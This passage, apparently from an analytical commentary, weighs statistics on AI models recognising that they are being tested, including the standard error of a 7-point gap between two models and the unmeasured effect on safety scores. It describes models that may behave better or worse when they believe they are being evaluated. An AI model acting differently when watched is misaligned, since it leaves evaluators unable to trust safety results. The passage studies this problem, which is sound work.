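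The 7-point gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could also be partly due to chance. Its standard error would be about 5 points with 200 transcripts per model, and about 2 points with 1,000. The figures are reasonable evidence that test recognition is increasing, but weaker evidence of how fast it is increasing.

They also don't show how large the effect on safety scores is, which is cheema's main complaint. A model might recognise a test and behave better, or misread its purpose and behave worse, and both would count towards the 43%. To correct a before-and-after comparison, a developer would need to know how much each model's rate of harmful behaviour changes when the model believes it is being tested.
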